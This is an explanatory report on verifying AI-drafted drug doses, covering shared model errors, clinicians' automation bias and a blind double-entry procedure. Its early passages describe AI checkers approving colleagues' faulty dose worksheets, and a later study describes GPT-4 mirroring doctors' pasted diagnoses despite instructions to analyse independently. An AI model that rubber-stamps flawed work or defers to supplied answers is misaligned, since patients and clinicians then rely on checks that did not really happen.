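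Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 worksheets that lacked it. GPT-6 Luna got 17 of its own calculations right but accepted 16 of the 20 faulty worksheets. Both models could apply the correction but sometimes failed to do so when checking a colleague's answer. This looks much like confirmation bias in people, although the test can't show whether the cause is similar.

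The last column suggests a remedy, which is to have the model calculate the dose without seeing the colleague's work and have a program compare the two answers. With GPT-6 Luna, this would have produced a mismatch for all 20 wrong results and reduced false alarms from 7 to 3. With Claude Opus 5.5, it would have reduced false alarms from 6 to none. It would not have helped Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test used 20 versions of a single calculation, chosen because models had already made errors on it.

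### What the checkers were never asked to doubt

In Nusrat's test, the colleague's inputs were all correct, and the planted errors were all in the formula, the units or the arithmetic. So the test leaves out the errors that separate data entry is meant to catch.

A model that is given 24 kg as the weight of the 11 kg child will approve a colleague's dose of 360 mg, whether or not it can see the worksheet. The 96.7% detection rate therefore does not measure how well models catch mistyped weights. To test that, researchers would have to also give the checking model the patient's record, introduce errors into the values copied from it, and compare a model that sees the first set of inputs with one that has to find the values in the record itself.

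A model might still flag 360 mg as a high dose for a toddler. That would be a plausibility review, at which models have some skill. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, tested 18 models and 27 hospital pharmacists with questions about prescriptions that had faults such as unsuitable doses. The best models matched or beat the pharmacists on certain tasks, though the questions came from training textbooks and the pharmacists had to answer without reference books. Doses for patients with damaged kidneys may be harder, since Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, describe models' recommendations for these patients as inaccurate and inconsistent.

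### Whether a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

A hospital could have one model draft a dose and another check it or, more simply, run the same model twice. Nusrat ran five of the cheaper models twice, a day apart. GPT-6 Luna got 39 calculations wrong the first time. It got 20 of those wrong again, 12 with the same wrong value, so comparing the two runs would have missed 12 of the 39 errors (31%). For the other four models, it would have missed between 8% and 29%. In the Japanese transplant registry, operators who retyped their own forms also missed 31% of errors.

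Different models can make the same mistake. In the main test, 47 wrong answers matched the result of omitting the distance correction, and they included answers from Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. Knight and Leveson's programmers similarly made the same mistake as one another with cosines, without having discussed it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they tended to pick the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. This makes it hard for a hospital to choose a checker, because a weak model raises too many false alarms and a strong one is more likely to share the first model's errors. The problem may be smaller for dose calculations, which can go wrong in many ways. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models will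 sometimes pick the same one by chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But a surprising event can make any forecasters, human or AI, err together, and nothing similar happens when a model copies a weight from a record.

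Results were more hopeful in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, which tested how well four models found medication errors in 60 children's prescriptions, in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and every model was correct in both languages on only 23 prescriptions. The lowest score corresponds to 32 correct answers, so at least nine of those 32 prescriptions were missed by a model or language version that scored higher overall. The models' errors therefore did not all fall on the same prescriptions, and a second model could have caught some of them.

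Which models are paired can matter more than how many are used. On the 20 calculations with the distance correction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have approved all of its own mistakes, while GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon would have caught them all. A hospital can find out how well a pair works only by testing both models on the calculations it uses. It would also need to know how often the two take the same wrong value from a patient's record, which none of these studies measured. Ye and colleagues came closest, but they used five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same instructions, so all five could misread a record in the same way.

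## People reviewing automated calculations, and how separate entry would work

A clinician will usually have to approve an AI-drafted dose, even if a second model has checked it. The quickest way is to read through the calculation. But people tend to accept a computer's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use software for advice, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

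### When the computer's advice is wrong

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that resembles the task of approving a dose. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous as written, for example because the dose was wrong. For three patients, the prescribing program gave a correct warning. For another three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew that it wouldn't. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

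| Warnings | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings prevented most of the errors, which is a good reason to have them. But students with a faulty program did much worse than students with no program. The researchers had told them that the warnings were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the same screen. Interruptions made no detectable difference.

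Qualified doctors make the same kind of mistake. Lyell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Goddard and colleagues, in which some general practitioners switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. Experience only partly prevents this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

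Rating a mammogram takes judgement, but a weight can be read from the record, so a clinician who looks it up should resist a wrong draft more easily than those radiologists did. However, Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it.

Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got unaltered advice. These averages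 include the three cases without errors, so the gap on the other three was probably about twice as wide.

### Showing the reviewer where a number came from

Having the AI explain its draft may not help reviewers catch more errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

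In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations, which are closer to what a dosing program might show. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where a source seemed to support it. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions, because the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random.

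A dosing program could mislead a reviewer in the same way by displaying "weight 24" beside a link to the nurse's note. The link is real and the note does contain "24 lb", but the reviewer may trust the link without opening it and never see the "lb".

These experiments included far more errors than a good system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations (0.6%), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, but improvements were more common. So a hospital whose AI is seldom wrong could see fewer errors overall, even if its staff accept most of the wrong drafts. The purpose of a separate check is to catch the wrong drafts that remain.

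### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer is too trusting, a hospital could add another. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two relevant experiments. In both, students flew a simulated aircraft by watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when something happened. A computerised aid told them when to press. The students knew that the gauges and map, unlike the aid, were always right.

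In one experiment, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. The aid still improved performance over all 100 events, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

In the other experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and telling students that they must verify the instructions did not significantly help. Students who had been taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

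The experiment is good evidence against having a second reviewer check the same screen, but not against separate entry, because both students saw the aid's instructions as they worked. The second student also had a set of multiplication problems to do, so the experiment in effect tested a check by a busy colleague primed by the aid.

A cue about where to look may work better than a general reminder to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a coloured rating of each piece of advice, based on judgements by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

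For a dose, such a rating would help only if the other models detected the error. If they all misread 24 lb as 24 kg, the reviewer would see a green light beside 360 mg and might look even less closely. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) similarly found that eye doctors spent less time on images the software had marked green, although they knew it assessed only a limited number of signs.

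### Answering before seeing the computer's answer

Several researchers have asked people to commit to an answer before showing them the computer's, so that they can't copy it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments. In both, people judged more accurately before they saw wrong AI advice than after. When the advice was right, seeing it first seemed to help in the smaller experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger one.

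However, people who answer before seeing the AI's answer may cling to their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, using radiology images. Participants who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Experts in particular make less use of good advice when they answer first, according to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024).

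Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear advantage to doctors seeing an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. They had 70 American doctors work through difficult diagnoses with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's opinion first was significantly better. That makes sense, because relying on the AI was usually sensible. GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%, doctors without it scored 75%, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice.

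Their trial also found that doctors' answers influenced GPT-4. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had not seen a doctor's answers. The analysis was small and unplanned, but the difference is large. A check on an AI-drafted dose should therefore hide the clinician's entry from the model as well as the model's draft from the clinician.

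Answering first should be more useful in dosing than in diagnosis. People who disagree about a child's weight can check the record, whereas doctors may have nothing to settle a disagreement about a diagnosis, so each can reasonably keep their own view. Fogliato's finding suggests that people might not bother to check the record, so software should hold the dose until they do.

None of these experiments tested separate data entry on a dose calculation. They give good reasons to hide the AI's draft, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many wrong doses it would catch by doing so.

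### A procedure for AI-drafted doses

The following procedure combines ideas that researchers have tested separately, mainly double data entry and answering first.

1. The AI model reads the patient's record and drafts a dose. The software stores its inputs, formula and result where the clinician can't see them.
2. A clinician finds each input in the source record and chooses the formula from the protocol, the hospital's written rule for dosing that drug.
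3. The clinician enters the inputs, with their units and dates, in a conventional calculator that uses fixed formulas and no language model. Once the clinician submits the entry, nobody can change it without leaving a trace.
4. The software compares the two sets of inputs, the two formulas and the two doses.
5. If everything matches, the clinician sees the AI's draft and decides whether to approve the dose. If anything differs, the software holds the dose and names the item that differs without showing either value. The clinician reads that item again in the source record, and the model extracts it again in a new session without seeing the first answer.
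6. If the entries still differ, another clinician reads the source record and decides.

The date matters because a growing child's record may hold several weights. If the model uses a weight of 9 kg from six months ago, it drafts a dose of 135 mg instead of 165 mg, which is 18% too low but would not look odd to a reviewer. If a clinician separately enters today's weight and date, comparing the entries reveals both the wrong number and the reason for it.

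The software should hide the values after a mismatch because a number on the screen can sway someone who already has an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of estimates made from pathology images, people's final figures were on average about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's. They relied more on the AI's figure when they were short of time. A clinician who entered a weight of 11 kg and then saw 24 kg on the screen probably wouldn't choose a figure halfway between them, but might well decide that 24 kg must be right.

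The AI's result should not come from the same calculator, or a faulty formula there would spoil both doses.

### One child and three faults

The procedure can be tried on the child from the first example, who weighs 11 kg (24 lb) and should get 15 mg per kilogram per dose, or 165 mg. Suppose the protocol states this as 60 mg per kilogram a day in four equal doses.

| Fault | AI's draft | Clinician's entry | Outcome |
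|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads 24 lb as 24 kg | 24 kg, 360 mg | 11 kg, 165 mg | Caught |
| AI forgets to divide the daily dose by four | 11 kg, 660 mg | 11 kg, 165 mg | Caught if the clinician chose the formula separately |
| Record wrongly reads 24 kg | 24 kg, 360 mg | 24 kg, 360 mg | Missed |

If the AI misreads the weight, a clinician who starts from the record still sees "24 lb" and has to enter a unit. The calculator should have no default unit, so that nobody can type 24 and leave "kg" in place by accident. It should also convert the units, which removes a calculation that a person could get wrong.

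**The AI picks the wrong formula.** Both entries contain the correct weight, so comparing inputs alone would not reveal this fault. The doses differ only if the clinician read the protocol and chose the formula without help. If the calculator opens with the AI's formula already selected to save time, the clinician enters 11 kg and gets 660 mg, and the software reports a match even though this is four times the correct dose.

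Even a clinician who chooses separately could mistake the daily dose for a single dose, just as the two Edinburgh radiographers each forgot the second beam. A protocol that gives the amount for a single dose, with a worked example, would make this mistake less likely. For drugs that can be dosed on either ideal or actual body weight, the calculator should have the clinician enter which one they used, and compare that entry too.

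**The record is wrong.** The model and the clinician both work correctly from it and agree on more than twice the right dose. Many pharmacy systems can check whether a dose falls within a normal range, and the American Pharmacists Association's *ISMP releases updated medication safety best practices* encourages community pharmacies to use patients' weights for this. But the 360 mg dose would pass a per-kilogram check, because 360 mg divided by the recorded 24 kg is exactly 15 mg/kg.

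The check needs information that does not come from the recorded weight, such as a growth chart, the 10.5 kg that a clinic recorded last month, or a nurse's observation of the child. The surest method is to weigh the child again, on a different scale if anyone suspects the first is inaccurate.

### Keeping the draft out of sight

The clinician must not see the AI's dose anywhere before entering the inputs. Hiding it in the calculator achieves little if the model has already written 360 mg into the order, the progress note or the syringe label. The draft dose should stay out of the record until the comparison is finished.

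A summary can also reveal the answer. Suppose a model has condensed the patient's notes, as many now do, and the summary gives the weight as 24 kg. A clinician who takes the weight from the summary is copying the AI's input, even though the dose is hidden. The clinician has to open the entry the nurse made at the scale. For the same reason, the software should not highlight the line the model used. If it highlights an old weight, the clinician will probably enter that weight too.

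Repeat prescriptions are harder to keep blind. A nurse who has given the child 165 mg since Monday knows what answer to expect, and no software can hide that. A pharmacist who has not met the patient is a better choice for the separate entry, but can't see whether the weight is plausible. A hospital could have the pharmacist enter the inputs and the nurse confirm that the weight suits the child.

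Hospitals would also need to check whether staff work blind, since written policies for independent checks have often failed on the wards. Software logs can make this easier by recording whether the clinician opened the weight record before entering a weight, and whether the entry came before or after the draft appeared. A clinician who never opens the record but whose entries always match the AI's is probably getting the number from somewhere else.

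### When the clinician makes the typing error

Anyone who retypes a value may mistype it. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students entered wrong doses unrelated to the planted errors for 94 of 4,065 medicines (2.3%). With separate entry, such an error causes a mismatch between the two figures, and does harm only if staff then choose the wrong one.

How much harm depends on three rates. Let a be the rate at which the AI takes a wrong input, h the rate at which the clinician enters one, and r the share of mismatches that end with the wrong figure. Leaving aside the rare cases where both are wrong, the share of doses that are wrong after the check is about

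r(a + h),

compared with a if nobody checks at all. The table assumes that one mismatch in twenty ends badly. The clinician's error rate is either 0.34%, as in the Japanese registry, or 3.2%, as in the study of glucose readings typed in clinics. The AI's rates are illustrative, and all figures are per 10,000 doses.

| AI's errors | Clinician's errors | Mismatches | Wrong doses left |
|---|---|---|---|
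| 100 | 34 | 134 | 7 |
| 100 | 320 | 420 | 21 |
| 20 | 34 | 54 | 3 |
| 20 | 320 | 340 | 17 |
| 10 | 320 | 330 | 17 |

The check removes most of the AI's errors when the clinician is careful, but when the clinician is rushed it only reduces wrong doses from 20 to 17, and staff have to investigate 340 mismatches. In the last row, the check increases wrong doses from the AI's 10 to 17. If one in twenty mismatches is resolved to a wrong dose, separate entry reduces wrong doses only if the clinician errs less than 19 times as often as the AI.

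The objection to retyping will therefore get stronger as models improve, and the best answer to it is to resolve mismatches correctly. If only one in a hundred mismatches ended with the wrong figure, the rushed clinician in the last row would leave about 3 wrong doses instead of 17. To help people resolve mismatches correctly, the procedure sends them back to the record without showing them either value.

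Where a scale sends its readings directly to the calculator, nobody has to retype the weight, and the check can concentrate on the formula.

### Which doses are worth the time

If a clinician has to calculate the dose anyway, the AI's draft saves no time on the calculation. But it gives the hospital a second calculation without a second member of staff. The AI and the clinician each supply one entry, and each entry is a check on the other.

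Separate data entry is worthwhile when a wrong dose could do serious harm. ISMP's advice is a reasonable starting point because it limits independent double checks to the high-alert medicines with the greatest risk of error. Pharmacy Times' *Implement These 3 Targeted Best Practices* gives chemotherapy, heparin and opioid infusions, and intravenous insulin as examples. Children's doses of other drugs with a narrow safety margin would be sensible additions.

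The value of separate entry depends on the type of input as well as the drug. It helps most when the AI had to find a value in free text, choose among several values or convert a unit. It adds little for an adult on a fixed dose, because there is no input to get wrong.

Clinicians would need to repeat the entry only when someone calculates or changes the dose. A child who takes a medicine four times a day for five days gets 20 doses from one calculation. The nurse still has to check the drug, the patient and the amount in the syringe each time, but does not need to recheck the calculation unless there is a new weight or kidney result. This would take far less time than repeating the check at every dose, which the Sydney hospital required for most medicines.

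Emergencies need another method because there may be no time to enter the data twice during a resuscitation, and holding a dose over a mismatch could be more dangerous than a modest error. Staff could calculate the likely emergency doses when the child is admitted, check them by separate entry, and keep a list of them at the bedside.

The procedure also depends on clinicians who can do the calculation. A pharmacy educator quoted in Drug Topics (2026) argues that schools must keep teaching dose calculation by hand, because people who never learned it can only approve an AI's dose without verifying it. With separate entry, a calculator does the arithmetic, but the clinician still has to choose the right weight and formula.

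### American rules and safety guidance

The main US document on how clinicians review software advice is *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on January 29, 2026. It explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. One of the four conditions for this exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

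The FDA recommends that developers meet that condition by identifying the inputs, explaining how users should obtain them, and describing in plain language how the program works and how well it did in testing. The program should also point out missing or unexpected values. None of these recommendations requires a clinician to enter the inputs again or involves a second person. "Independent" here means that the clinician has enough information to judge the advice, even if they are looking at the AI's answer as they do so.

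The FDA defines automation bias in the guidance and notes that it gets worse when people have to act quickly. It therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a proper review. National Law Review points out that this could cover many health care settings. A program that fails the condition is not banned, but remains subject to regulation as a device.

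Separate entry is compatible with the FDA's advice to show clinicians the AI's inputs if the software hides them only until the clinician submits an entry, then reveals them along with the AI's reasoning. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other approaches that allow an independent review.

Medication-safety organisations have said less about AI-drafted doses. ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, updated in 2026, covers 25 safety issues, none of them about AI. ISMP's general advice on independent double checks does not require separate entry.

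ECRI, the patient-safety organisation that owns ISMP, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its annual list of health technology hazards (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). The recommendations in HIT Consultant's coverage include verifying a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable person, auditing the tools regularly and training staff in their limits. A quick read-through by a pharmacist would satisfy the advice to verify. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacists Are Critical to Ensure Safe, Ethical Integration of AI* reports that the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists wants pharmacists to help design and introduce AI tools. That would at least give them a say in whether an AI tool's draft appears before or after their own calculation.
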